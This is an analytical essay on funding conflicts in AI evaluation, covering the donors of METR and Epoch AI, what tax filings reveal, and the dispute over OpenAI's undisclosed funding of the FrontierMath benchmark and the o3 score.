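Open Philanthropy ended public notes mainly because some of them unnecessarily infringed on the privacy of its staff and grantees. This is a fairly strong argument against disclosing personal ties. The OpenAI page stated who lived with whom and who was engaged to whom, and an employee of a small charity might reasonably object to that. It is a much weaker argument against disclosing a billionaire's shares in an AI company, because disclosing them reveals nothing about the grantee.

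A second argument is that the people who choose the grants don't own the shares. Good Ventures has no staff, and Tuna says she trusts Coefficient's grantmakers because they are closest to the work. This makes it less likely that the donors steer money towards evaluators who are kind to Anthropic. But the donors' wishes do influence Coefficient. In July 2026, Coefficient wrote that Good Ventures had long preferred to spend faster, and that Coefficient now deferred to that preference more because it expected more money. The preference was about the pace of giving, not about any evaluator, but an evaluator that knows where its grant comes from might be cautious without being told to be.

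Tax filings and news reports help a determined researcher more than an ordinary reader, though funders could also point to them as evidence that the stakes are already public. To check one of Epoch's reports, a reader would have to find out that Coefficient is its largest donor, that Good Ventures supplies most of Coefficient's money, and what Moskovitz and Tuna own. The funder already knows all of this and could state it in one sentence.

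The best objection to putting a note on every grant is probably that people would stop reading the notes. Coefficient has made thousands of grants, and a warning about Anthropic is pointless on a grant for bed nets. A funder could limit this problem by adding notes only to grants for organisations that assess the company in question or its direct competitors. Critics might also use the notes to dismiss good evaluators, as Gyges did with METR's disclosures. That is a real drawback, but critics can find the large stakes anyway, and an evaluator looks worse when they do so before its funder has mentioned them.

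A single page that every relevant entry links to would take even less work. GiveWell (2017), which recommends global health charities, has kept such a page about its relationship with Coefficient for nine years. In four short paragraphs, GiveWell explains that Tuna sits on its board, that its chief executive sits on Coefficient's, and that Coefficient and Good Ventures together may pay for no more than 20% of its operating expenses. Coefficient could use a page of about the same length to describe its main donors' direct stakes in AI companies, update it once a year, and link to it from the entries for Redwood and for the evaluators that Coefficient funds.

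## Tax filings and donors' stakes in AI companies

Funders that publish nothing about their investments may still have to report them to the tax authorities. US nonprofits file an annual return, most of which is public. Public charities such as METR file Form 990. Private foundations, which usually depend on one family's money, file Form 990-PF, which reveals much more.

| | Form 990 (public charities) | Form 990-PF (private foundations) |
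|---|---|---|
| Donors | Sizes of large gifts, without names in the public copy | Names of large contributors |
| Grants paid | US recipients by name, foreign ones usually only by region | Recipients by name, with purpose and amount |
| Investments | Totals for broad classes | Totals, plus attached lists of holdings |

Readers can't identify METR's donors from its own tax return, but they can find a private foundation's grant to METR in the foundation's return. A US public charity's grant to Apollo Research, which is headquartered in London, might appear on the charity's return only as money sent to Europe.

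### What one foundation's return shows

Good Ventures Foundation's *Form 990-PF* for the year to June 2023 gives a fairly full account of its spending. The foundation had assets of $5.86 billion and no employees, and it paid out about $321 million in grants. The listed grants include funding for AI safety, farm animal welfare in Brazil and malnutrition in Chad.

FAR.AI received $49,500 for a research prize. The Alignment Research Center received $1.25 million for "research related to AI alignment". METR was then a team inside the center, but the return doesn't show whether any of this money paid for the team's work. A search for "ARC" would also turn up $3 million for the Arc Research Institute, an unrelated biomedical organisation in Palo Alto.

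The return is less clear about what Good Ventures owned. Corporate shares and "other" investments made up 81% of its assets. The form requires an attached list for each category, but an entry can be an investment fund or holding company whose own holdings the return doesn't show. Good Ventures reported a year's sales of "alternative investments", worth $288 million, on a single line. It also confirmed that it held more than 2% of at least one business, but that question on the form doesn't require the business's name.

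### How late the returns appear

A nonprofit has four and a half months after the end of its financial year to file its tax return, and can get six months more. Good Ventures applied for an extension on its return for the year to June 2023. With the full extension, a grant it made in July 2022 didn't have to appear in a return until May 2024, 22 months later. Websites that republish returns can add to the delay. In January 2026, the newest return on ProPublica's page for the Good Ventures Foundation was for the year to June 2024.

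For METR, the delay covers the period that critics care about most. It received $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, the month its staff started work inside Anthropic. If METR reports by calendar year and takes the extension, its 2026 return will be due in November 2027, a year after it published its assessment of Anthropic.

### How intermediaries hide the source

Suppose an early Anthropic investor puts $10 million of shares into a donor-advised fund and recommends a $1 million grant to an evaluator. The public copy of the sponsoring charity's return omits the investor's name and lists the grant among thousands of others, without showing whose account it came from. The evaluator's return shows a contribution without a name. Both returns could be complete and correct, yet a reader could not use them to link the investor to the evaluator. Tallinn's gift to Epoch AI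 through such a fund is public because Epoch chose to publish it.

Pooling donors' money makes the source of a grant hard to trace. The Good Ventures return includes four grants, totalling $5.87 million, to the EA Infrastructure Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, two pooled funds that grew out of the effective altruism movement. The return doesn't show which organisations the funds then supported, and even a full list of the funds' grants wouldn't show whose money paid for each one. A reader could only divide each grant among donors in proportion to their contributions. If Good Ventures had supplied 40% of a pool that gave an evaluator $500,000, a reader could reasonably attribute $200,000 of the grant to Good Ventures.

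A holding company hides the asset but not the donor. If a family keeps its Anthropic shares in a private company and gives that company to its foundation, the investments listed in the foundation's tax return may show only the company's name and a value, so a search for "Anthropic" would find nothing.

These gaps will soon matter much more. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026), Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. If one of them then gives shares to a donor-advised fund whose sponsor reports by calendar year, the sponsor may not have to file the return covering that gift until November 2028.

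### The Anthropic stake that Moskovitz and Tuna gave away

Moskovitz invested in the 2021 funding round that Tallinn led, and he served as a nonvoting board observer. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) reported that the stake he and Tuna moved to a nonprofit was worth $500 million and that the nonprofit would reinvest the returns.

*One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report from a year later, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. The newspaper reported that the couple made the transfer in early 2025 so that they wouldn't personally profit from selling the shares, which it described as worth billions by then. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

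Good Ventures is the obvious candidate to have received the stake, but these reports don't confirm it. The couple could have used another private foundation, or a different kind of nonprofit that files Form 990, whose return might never name Anthropic. Good Ventures' returns for the years to June 2023 and June 2024 don't show whether it received the stake, because both years ended before the transfer.

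The stake could first appear in Good Ventures' return for the year to June 2025, which was due by May 2026 if the foundation took the full extension. The list of contributions must give a description, a value and a date for any gift of shares. The list of investments at the end of the year provides a second check. The foundation's totals are much less useful, because it received $1.9 billion of contributions in the year to June 2023 and $801 million in the following year, so an extra $500 million wouldn't stand out.

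Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its share sale, is less likely to reveal the couple's stake. US rules require such a document to name directors, senior executives and anyone who owns more than 5% of the company, and the couple probably owned less than 1%. But large institutional investors, including some foundations, report their holdings of listed US shares to the Securities and Exchange Commission every quarter. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so if the nonprofit has to file one of these reports, its Anthropic holding could become public as early as February 2027.

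Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, made an unrelated $500 million investment in Anthropic, and its stake sold for $884 million in 2024 to help repay customers, according to Fortune (2025).

### From $500 million to $7.7 billion

A more precise claim spread online in September 2026. In a post on X, kevinnbass (2026) wrote that Good Ventures held the couple's stake, that the stake had grown from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months, and that it made up most of the foundation's portfolio. He concluded that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll".

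The $7.7 billion figure appears to be calculated from Anthropic's valuation, which rose from $61.5 billion in March 2025 to $965 billion by June 2026 (Fortune, 2026). A $500 million stake at the first valuation would be worth about $7.8 billion at the second. The figure almost certainly doesn't come from a tax return, because sixteen months after early 2025 is mid-2026, and Good Ventures' return for the year to June 2026 wasn't due until November at the earliest.

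The calculation is sound if the stake was worth $500 million in March 2025. But Fortune published that figure in November 2025, two months after another funding round valued Anthropic at $183 billion. If the $500 million was an estimate of the stake's value by November, rather than at the time of the transfer, the couple gave away a much smaller share of the company.

| When the stake was worth $500 million | Anthropic's valuation then | Implied share of the company | Value in June 2026 | Value at the November 2026 listing |
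|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $61.5 billion | 0.81% | $7.8 billion | $12.2 billion |
| September 2025 | $183 billion | 0.27% | $2.6 billion | $4.1 billion |

The values in the table don't account for any shares the nonprofit may have sold, or for new shares that Anthropic has issued since, which reduce every existing owner's percentage. If the nonprofit's percentage had fallen by a tenth, the $7.8 billion would be about $7.1 billion. The New York Times described the stake as worth "billions", which fits either row.

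The claim that Anthropic shares make up most of Good Ventures' portfolio is also hard to confirm. Good Ventures had $7.94 billion of assets in June 2024. If those assets kept their value, a $7.7 billion stake added to them would be 49% of the total. The stake could be more than half if Good Ventures has since spent some of its other assets, or well below half if they have grown.

It is therefore plausible but unconfirmed that the shares are worth more than $7 billion and that Good Ventures holds them. The payroll claim is wrong, because METR takes no cash from Anthropic and a grant from a foundation that owns a company's shares is not a payment from the company. But the post identified a real incentive. If a nonprofit holds the shares and uses the returns for grants, a rise in Anthropic's share price means more money for the causes it supports, even though Moskovitz and Tuna gain nothing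 personally.

### Following one grant towards METR

The 2023 return shows that Good Ventures paid $769,680 for "Longview Philanthropy's collaborative AI policy work". METR lists pooled funds run by Longview among its supporters, so this grant comes close to linking an Anthropic shareholder to METR through a foundation and a pooled fund.

| Step | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Moskovitz buys Anthropic shares | News reports, and his statement to the New York Times | The number of shares |
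| Moskovitz and Tuna fund Good Ventures | The 2023 return, which names both as major contributors | Any link to the Anthropic shares, which they kept until 2025 |
| Good Ventures pays $769,680 for Longview's work | The same return, which lists Effective Ventures Foundation USA as the recipient | How Longview spent the money |
| Some of the money enters Longview's pooled funds | None | Everything |
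| The pooled funds support METR | METR's list of supporters | The amount and date |

The grant was for policy work, so it is quite possible that none of it went into a pooled fund or reached METR. A diagram could accurately connect Moskovitz to Good Ventures, Good Ventures to Longview, and Longview to METR without showing that any of the grant reached METR, but a viewer would naturally assume that money had flowed from Moskovitz to METR.

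Even if the whole $769,680 had reached METR, it wouldn't have come from Anthropic shares, because the couple still owned theirs at the time. A grant from Anthropic shareholders could still create a conflict of interest, but METR's income from it wouldn't have depended on Anthropic's share price.

### What the critics argue

Gyges also reports that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the research institute RAND, and that Coefficient Giving had funded that programme. Gyges suspects that Coefficient gave RAND the money on the understanding that METR would get it, but admits to having no proof.

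Tax records add a little to the case. Grantable's *Good Ventures Foundation*, a page compiled from public sources, lists $10.5 million from the foundation to RAND in 2023. This may well be unrelated to the METR money, which is a similar amount but which Gyges describes as part of METR's most recent funding in September 2026. A more ordinary explanation for RAND's choice is that RAND and METR were already partners on Canary, which the Audacious Project funded, and few other organisations do METR's kind of testing.

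Gyges's wider argument doesn't depend on RAND. Karnofsky, Coefficient's former chief executive, has since married Daniela Amodei, now Anthropic's president, and works at Anthropic himself. METR thanked him in some of its early work, and several prominent METR employees previously held senior positions at Coefficient. Gyges accepts that METR has mostly cut its financial tie to Coefficient, but distrusts the personal ties that remain. Gyges also objects to METR receiving free tokens, which could be worth millions of dollars, and doubts that an organisation with about 35 employees could keep track of a company with thousands.

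The objection about staff numbers is probably the easiest to address, given how much money METR has raised. But hiring more people would not necessarily make an evaluator more independent, since it could still have the same donors and friendships, and even a completely unconnected evaluator could miss almost everything if it had only a few employees.

Other critics have focused on individuals. Curi reported that one of the lead outside investigators of OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and that an Anthropic employee had just left to work at METR. Some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing safety groups too close to the top companies. This matters in practice because the government and the companies were then deciding which evaluators to trust, and consultancies and defence contractors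 also do this work.

In November 2026, Bak-Coleman took the broadest approach and published an interactive map of the ties between AI companies, their investors, charities and the members of the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman describes a pattern in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities set up supposedly independent evaluators, and staff move freely between all of them. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" funded the organisations that checked them.

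The oil comparison is a good test of whether people in AI safety have grown too used to their own funding arrangements. Most of them would probably distrust an environmental inspector whose main donor owned a large stake in Shell. They would presumably want to see the inspector's reports before alleging corruption, but they would also think the inspector should have had a different donor.

A map is much more useful for finding ties than for judging how much they matter. The same line could represent the $49,500 that Good Ventures gave FAR.AI in the year to June 2023 and Coefficient's grant of more than $28 million in 2025. A map can also make almost anyone look compromised. Good Ventures' 2023 return includes grants to the Brookings Institution and Brigham and Women's Hospital, so a map with enough lines could connect Anthropic to a hospital's research on brain disease. Bak-Coleman says that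 the map isn't exhaustive, that it was made with extensive help from AI, and that readers should report mistakes.

### How a shared donor could affect a finding

Critics have shown that some people who fund AI safety work also invested in Anthropic. These investments could bias an evaluation only if someone at the evaluator expected a reward for a favorable finding, or a penalty for an unfavorable one, and changed the result. None of the critics has produced an example of METR doing this.

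METR's direct financial incentive to avoid criticizing Anthropic is probably weak. If the nonprofit has $7.7 billion of Anthropic shares and a critical METR report permanently lowers the share price by 1%, the stake would lose $77 million. Private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, so the loss might reduce the nonprofit's total grants by about $3.9 million a year. If METR received 2% of those grants, it would lose $77,000 a year, less than 1% of what it spent in 2024. METR would probably lose far more in donations if it got a reputation for going easy on Anthropic.

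A grantmaker could punish a harsh report by refusing to renew a whole grant. But the staff of a grantmaker like Coefficient don't own the shares, and Moskovitz and Tuna, who gave them away, have said they don't want to profit from them. Moskovitz might not even prefer a favorable report. He told the New York Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. A report that made Anthropic's models look dangerous would support his position, though it would cost the nonprofit money.

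Funders are more likely to influence evaluations by choosing whom to fund than by having findings changed. A grantmaker that thinks Anthropic is relatively responsible may feel more comfortable with evaluators who agree, and the people most hostile to Anthropic would then never get the money to do evaluations. Tax returns can't reveal this because they don't list rejected applicants. Selling the Anthropic shares wouldn't solve the problem, since the grantmaker's opinions would stay the same.

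The best evidence against crude favouritism is that METR criticised Anthropic's February 2026 risk report while Anthropic was regularly giving it access. One such review can't rule out a subtler bias, such as giving a familiar company the benefit of the doubt on a close question. A test for that would compare how evaluators with different funders judged the same evidence from the same company. Companies could arrange this by giving two evaluators identical access, but few outsiders currently see enough of the evidence.

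### METR's reply and the question of public trust

METR's spokesperson answered part of the criticism in Curi's article, saying that Christiano joined the OpenAI board after the Hugging Face investigation had ended. This addresses the charge that an investigator was examining a company her husband helped to oversee, but it doesn't show whether he and OpenAI were already discussing the appointment during the investigation. The article also says AI companies and safety officials argue that former lab employees are well suited to testing models.

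METR's refusal of company money is a good answer to the claim that Anthropic pays it, but it doesn't address the critics' more careful argument about donors who own shares in AI companies.

METR's variety of donors is a more relevant defence, but its donor list doesn't give amounts, so readers can't tell what share of its income came from donors with direct stakes in Anthropic. The critics' financial argument would be very weak if that share were 3% and strong if it were 60%.

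Bak-Coleman argues that an evaluator must look independent to a reasonable outsider, even if no influence has been proven. This standard comes from METR's own conflict policy, so METR can hardly reject it. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and considers that beside the point. Such transfers do matter somewhat, because an outsider would reasonably worry more about a donor who stood to become $7 billion richer. But an outsider might still be uneasy that the couple's spokesman won't name the nonprofit.

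Judging an evaluator by appearances can also be unfair. Someone who had read only the false claim that METR was on Anthropic's payroll would distrust METR, and no change to its funding would protect it from every false claim. METR's policy avoids this problem by using the standard of a fully informed outsider, but the public doesn't have the details, so even a careful reader can't yet tell whether the suspicion is fair.

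Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest publicly. METR could easily afford this, and the accountants could see donors' names and amounts that METR doesn't want to publish, though they would still have to ask the donors what they own. If they found that donors with direct stakes in Anthropic supplied, say, less than 5% of METR's income, that would largely answer the argument about money, but it wouldn't satisfy people who object to its staff's friendships.

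## OpenAI's undisclosed funding of the FrontierMath benchmark

For six weeks, Epoch AI kept secret that OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, Epoch's mathematics benchmark. The public learned of OpenAI's role only on the day the company announced a record score on the benchmark. METR's critics, by contrast, found ties between METR's donors and Anthropic but no undisclosed payment from an AI company.

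### How the funding became public

Good problems are expensive because mathematicians have to write and check each one. The investor Nat Friedman paid for a pilot, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. Epoch then approached several possible funders for the full benchmark, and OpenAI provided the money and some technical expertise.

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced the benchmark on 8 November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians helped create it, and a specialist would typically need hours or days to solve one problem. Epoch tested six leading models, none of which solved more than 2% of the problems. Epoch didn't name OpenAI as a funder in the announcement or the accompanying paper.

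On 20 December OpenAI presented a new model, o3, with a score of 25.2% on FrontierMath. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reported that Epoch added a sentence to its paper the same day to thank OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark".

The criticism began in January 2025, when an Epoch contractor complained on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk, that contributing mathematicians hadn't known about OpenAI's involvement. According to *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025), Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, apologised and said that the contract had prevented earlier disclosure. He also wrote that Epoch should have pushed harder to be open from the start, particularly with the mathematicians. Gary Marcus, a prominent sceptic of AI companies' claims, told Fortune that OpenAI's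 presentation of o3 was "manipulative and disgraceful", and asked the company to reveal its arrangements with Epoch and whether it had trained on the problems.

### The terms of the contract

Later that month, Epoch AI published the main terms:

- OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned. It has access to all of them and to their solutions, apart from 50 solutions that Epoch would hold back.
- Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results. It needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems or solutions with anyone else.
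- Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to name it publicly. Epoch asked before the November announcement and received permission shortly before the o3 launch.
- The contract allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

OpenAI's promise not to train its models on the problems was only verbal. A written promise would have been easier to enforce, but outsiders would still have struggled to check it, because AI companies keep their training data secret. The promise also covered only training. A company could still test many experimental models on the problems and keep whichever changes raised the score.

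The held-out set was meant to provide a check that didn't depend on trust, but Epoch's early description of it was wrong. In the apology, Besiroglu said the set was "unseen" by OpenAI and allowed Epoch to verify the company's results. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, then said Epoch was still developing it. Under the terms Epoch published, OpenAI would also see the set's 50 problems, but not their solutions.

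OpenAI never receives the solutions to 50 of the FrontierMath problems. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, considered this arrangement a sham. If Epoch could find mathematicians to solve the 50 problems, OpenAI could pay mathematicians to solve them too, and no rival company would have the same chance to prepare. Romer is right that the arrangement couldn't stop a company determined to cheat. It protects much better against carelessness, such as an engineer accidentally including a file of solutions in the training data.

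### What the mathematicians didn't know

Contributors were writing problems that OpenAI would own, and Epoch had asked them to sign non-disclosure agreements to keep the problems confidential. According to The Decoder's summary of the LessWrong post, most of them believed that their work would stay private and that only Epoch would use it.

Knowing about OpenAI's funding could have changed contributors' decisions. A mathematician worried about AI might have been glad to help a nonprofit measure the danger but unwilling to help OpenAI build a better model. Hard problems with reliable answers help a company improve its models, even if it only uses them to compare experimental versions. Another mathematician might have had no objection to OpenAI but wanted a higher fee from it than from a nonprofit.

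The contract explains only part of this failure. It stopped Epoch from naming OpenAI, but Epoch could have told every contributor that an AI company was paying, and it concedes that many didn't know. After 20 December OpenAI's role as funder was public, but contributors still received no message, according to bruce, an Effective Altruism Forum user who summarised the dispute there.

The contributors agreed to the work without knowing who the client was, which would have harmed them even if OpenAI had never opened the files. The harm is also hard to repair, because OpenAI still owns their problems after an apology.

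### What readers couldn't take into account

Readers of the November paper couldn't have known that OpenAI, whose models Epoch had tested, was paying for the benchmark. The lack of disclosure probably did little damage at first, because OpenAI's models scored as badly as the others.

The lack of full disclosure mattered far more in December. OpenAI had run the o3 test itself, so Epoch could not have marked the answers generously to serve its own financial interest. But OpenAI also had most of the solutions, which was more important, and Epoch's acknowledgement didn't mention this. It thanked OpenAI only for its "support", which could have meant anything from a large contract to some free advice. For about another month, a careful reader who had found the acknowledgement would still have thought that o3 had been tested on problems OpenAI had never seen.

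Disclosing the funding alone would therefore not have been enough. AEF-1, the evaluators' later standard, might not have helped much either, because it covers evaluations by outsiders. OpenAI got the 25.2% score by running its own test on a benchmark that looked independent. The disclosure needed to appear wherever the benchmark did, including in OpenAI's announcement.

Epoch could also have postponed its announcement until OpenAI agreed to be named, which turned out to take six weeks, though it might reasonably have feared a much longer wait. But an evaluator has the most leverage before it signs an agreement, and Epoch could have insisted then on naming OpenAI at publication.

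### Whether OpenAI's access raised the score

Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, said that the company hadn't trained on FrontierMath or anything derived from it, and hadn't used it to guide the development of o3. According to the statement that bruce reproduces, OpenAI downloaded the problems long after it had fixed o3's training data, and looked at the results only after choosing which version of the model to announce. This account is specific and fits the short time between the creation of the problems and the launch, but it comes from the company whose conduct was in question. Glazer said in January that he believed the score but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model independently.

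OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025. *OpenAI's o3* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Epoch published its own result on 18 April. The released model scored about 10%, well below the 25.2% that OpenAI had announced. However, BusinessGhana reported that OpenAI's December results had also included a lower figure, which matched Epoch's.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for the difference. OpenAI might have used a better scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and organise its work, or allowed more computing power per problem. The difference might also come from the problems, since OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 and Epoch used 290.

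The change in problems probably can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If the larger set included nearly all of those problems, the released model would have scored about 15% by solving the same 45 and none of the new ones.

The two companies' tests also used different models. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), from ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind another benchmark, reports that OpenAI said the released o3 was a different model from the December preview and had less computing power available when answering. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the released version was cheaper to run and more useful in general, Candid.Technology reported. On ARC Prize's visual puzzles, the preview scored 76% with limited computing power and 88% with much more, while the released model scored 53% at its medium setting. This fall was similar to the one on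 FrontierMath, although OpenAI didn't own ARC Prize's benchmark. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI said it had trained the preview on much of ARC Prize's public data, but had not directly trained the released model on it.

Epoch's April result therefore neither confirmed nor refuted the 25.2% score. It showed that people who used the released o3 wouldn't get that performance. This is a good reason to test released models independently, but it isn't evidence of cheating.

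There is some evidence against simple memorisation. A model that has memorised an answer shouldn't need enormous computing power to repeat it, yet o3's score depended heavily on how OpenAI ran it. Glazer found the same pattern in the announcement of o3-mini, a smaller model, which also had one score of 10% or less and another of at least 25%. He had the model's written reasoning from the higher-scoring run and described long internal dialogues in which the model caught its own errors, so it seems to have been working on the problems rather than recalling answers. This evidence doesn't rule out that OpenAI used the benchmark to improve its scaffold.

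Later models provide a better test, because Epoch can compare their scores on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with their scores on the rest. By 2026 FrontierMath had a main set, Tiers 1–3, and a smaller, harder set, Tier 4. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* give the results for two OpenAI models.

| Model and set | Problems whose solutions OpenAI had | Held-out problems |
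|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro, Tier 4 | 18% of 28 | 50% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tier 4 | 25% of 28 | 55% of 20 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, both models did better on the 20 held-out problems, the opposite of what cheating would produce. The most likely reason is that those problems happen to be easier for the models. Romer's objection doesn't apply to Tier 4, because OpenAI can't see the held-out problems there at all.

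The result for Tiers 1–3 is less reassuring. Epoch reports that the ten-point gap isn't statistically significant, but with only 53 held-out problems, a gap would have to reach roughly 15 points before chance was an unlikely explanation. If the gap did reflect an unfair advantage, GPT-5.4 Pro's true score would be about 42% rather than the published 50%. Testing on the held-out set can detect gross cheating but could easily miss an inflation of that size.

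Epoch could now run another test of whether OpenAI's models had seen the solutions. In June 2026 it corrected 135 of the benchmark's 350 problems and removed 12 more. Where the official answer had been wrong, a model that had seen the solutions would sometimes have repeated the error, which a model that worked out the problem itself would rarely have made. Epoch could look for these errors in its saved answers from OpenAI's models, and in those from other companies' models in case the errors were easy to make.

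None of this is direct evidence about the December preview. Most likely, o3 scored 25.2% legitimately by using a lot of computing power, but that conclusion depends partly on OpenAI's own statements.

### Whether Epoch kept its promises

Epoch promised to make information about industry funding and data access available to contributors before they took part, and to publicly disclose both kinds of agreement without waiting to be asked. Outsiders can check Epoch's public disclosures more easily than what it tells contributors.

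Epoch has added a conflict-of-interest statement to the November 2024 announcement. The statement covers funding, ownership and access, but it still has the placeholder "XX-XX-25" where the date identifying a version of the benchmark should be, which suggests that nobody went back to finish it.

Epoch AI's disclosures beside test results are mostly good. The GPT-5.4 post gives exact counts of the problems and solutions OpenAI has. When xAI paid for a test of its model Grok 4 and supplied computing credits, Epoch AI disclosed both and said it had not signed a non-disclosure agreement. It then published a score of 2% on Tier 4, an unflattering result for xAI. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) repeats the disclosure with the chart, so it also reaches people who never visit Epoch's website.

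Epoch AI's work for OpenAI in 2026 is a harder test of the promise. Epoch's funding page lists two new projects, a "FrontierMath Data Audit" and a verifier for a newer benchmark called FrontierMath: Open Problems.

The audit is presumably the one behind the June corrections. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter that announced the corrected benchmark, said that an audit had found errors in 42% of problems, but not that OpenAI was a client for such an audit. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the results page for the corrected version, discloses OpenAI's original funding and its access to part of the benchmark, but not the audit contract. Readers had a clear interest in knowing who paid because the corrections changed every company's scores, although it is natural for the owner of a set of problems to pay for corrections. There is no sign that the corrections favoured OpenAI.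 The rankings stayed similar, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came top with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, although Anthropic has no access to the private problems.

Epoch handled Open Problems better. This benchmark consists of questions that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve, so at the start there were no solutions to leak. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, which announced the pilot, disclosed a grant from Schmidt Sciences in its first line. Epoch sells access to the verifiers, the programs that check proposed solutions, and committed to offer them to everyone on the same terms. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* discloses that OpenAI was the only buyer as of July 2026 and that Epoch alone owns the benchmark.

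The sale still gives OpenAI an advantage, since it can privately check as many attempts as it likes. Buyers must tell Epoch and the problem's contributor about any success, but Epoch doesn't mention any requirement to report failures. If OpenAI made 10,000 attempts and one worked, the public might hear only about the successful attempt.

| Where Epoch wrote about the benchmark | OpenAI's payment | OpenAI's access |
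|---|---|---|
| November 2024 announcement, as amended | Disclosed | Disclosed in detail |
| Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the main page in mid-2026 | "Supported by OpenAI" | Not mentioned |
| Post on GPT-5.2 Pro | Not mentioned | Exact count for Tier 4 |
| Post on GPT-5.4 | Disclosed | Exact counts |
| Results page for the corrected Tier 4 | Original funding only | "A subset", with a link to the full statement |
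| June 2026 newsletter on the corrections | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Questions and answers on Open Problems | Disclosed | Disclosed |
| July 2026 newsletter on Open Problems | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Epoch has mostly kept the promise, because readers who look for OpenAI's role can now find it. Disclosure is weakest in its newsletter, which presumably reaches many people who won't open the funding page. One sentence in the June issue would have fixed the most important omission.

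### How much one case can establish

Epoch was a nonprofit with mostly philanthropic money and a mission to inform the public, and its staff apparently wanted to name OpenAI, but a contract clause prevented them. The FrontierMath case shows that an evaluator with these traits will not necessarily disclose its clients. Evaluators and their critics should therefore ask about confidentiality clauses as well as sums of money.

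This case doesn't show how often undisclosed funding occurs, and there may be no other cases or many. The public learned of OpenAI's funding because OpenAI eventually gave permission to disclose it and a contractor then complained. If a contract had permanently barred disclosure and only a few employees had known about it, the funding might never have become public.

The FrontierMath case is weak evidence of how donors who own shares in AI companies affect evaluators. OpenAI was a client that owned the test, held most of the solutions and could decide when Epoch named it as the funder. A foundation that makes a general grant normally has no such ownership, access or control.

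## Studies of whether funding biases findings and whether disclosure helps

Measuring how often funding changes an evaluator's findings would require comparing many evaluations with different funders, rather than looking at a single case like FrontierMath. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for frontier AI models. The best evidence comes from medical trials, laboratory experiments on advice, and a field trial with pollution auditors in India.

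### What researchers have measured in AI

The closest study is *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, which traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran them and to those organisations' funders. The AI companies ran 68% of the evaluations themselves. The outside evaluators drew their funding from a small, recurring set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and this funding was more concentrated than chance would explain. A few funders could therefore have wide influence, but the study doesn't measure whether their money changed any results.

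Even a researcher who tried to measure that would have little data, because the companies didn't run only about 166 of the evaluations (32%) themselves. Suppose AI companies had paid for half of those, and 76% of the paid evaluations were favourable to the company, against 60% of the others. A standard statistical test would detect that gap only about 60% of the time. The real chance would be lower, because a handful of evaluators run many of the evaluations, and a difference between two evaluators could come from their methods or subjects as easily as from their funding.

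*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason for the gap. Questions about evaluator independence are counterfactual, because nobody can observe what the same evaluator would have concluded about the same model with a different funder. The paper simulates AI companies, consumers, a regulator and an evaluator to get around such problems, but it uses the simulation to study whether benchmarks should keep their questions secret. The simulated funders give money to the AI companies, not to the evaluator.

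*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) found that third parties covered subjects such as bias and harmful content more broadly and rigorously than developers did. It compared evaluations by who conducted them rather than who paid for them, and it excluded METR's and Apollo's joint work with developers because that work concerns other risks. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) found that 12% of industry-funded AI papers from 2018 to 2022 were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding, but being highly cited doesn't show that a paper is biased.

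The medical review *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* compared the measured accuracy of software that looks for broken bones in scans between four industry-funded studies and 11 others. In the industry-funded studies, the software found 94% of fractures and correctly cleared 86% of patients without one. In the others, it found 89% and cleared 90%. For 1,000 patients, 200 of them with fractures, the industry-funded rates would mean ten more fractures found and 32 more false alarms. It isn't obvious that a manufacturer would prefer this, and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the comparison is very weak evidence of bias in either direction.

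### Medical trials that companies sponsor

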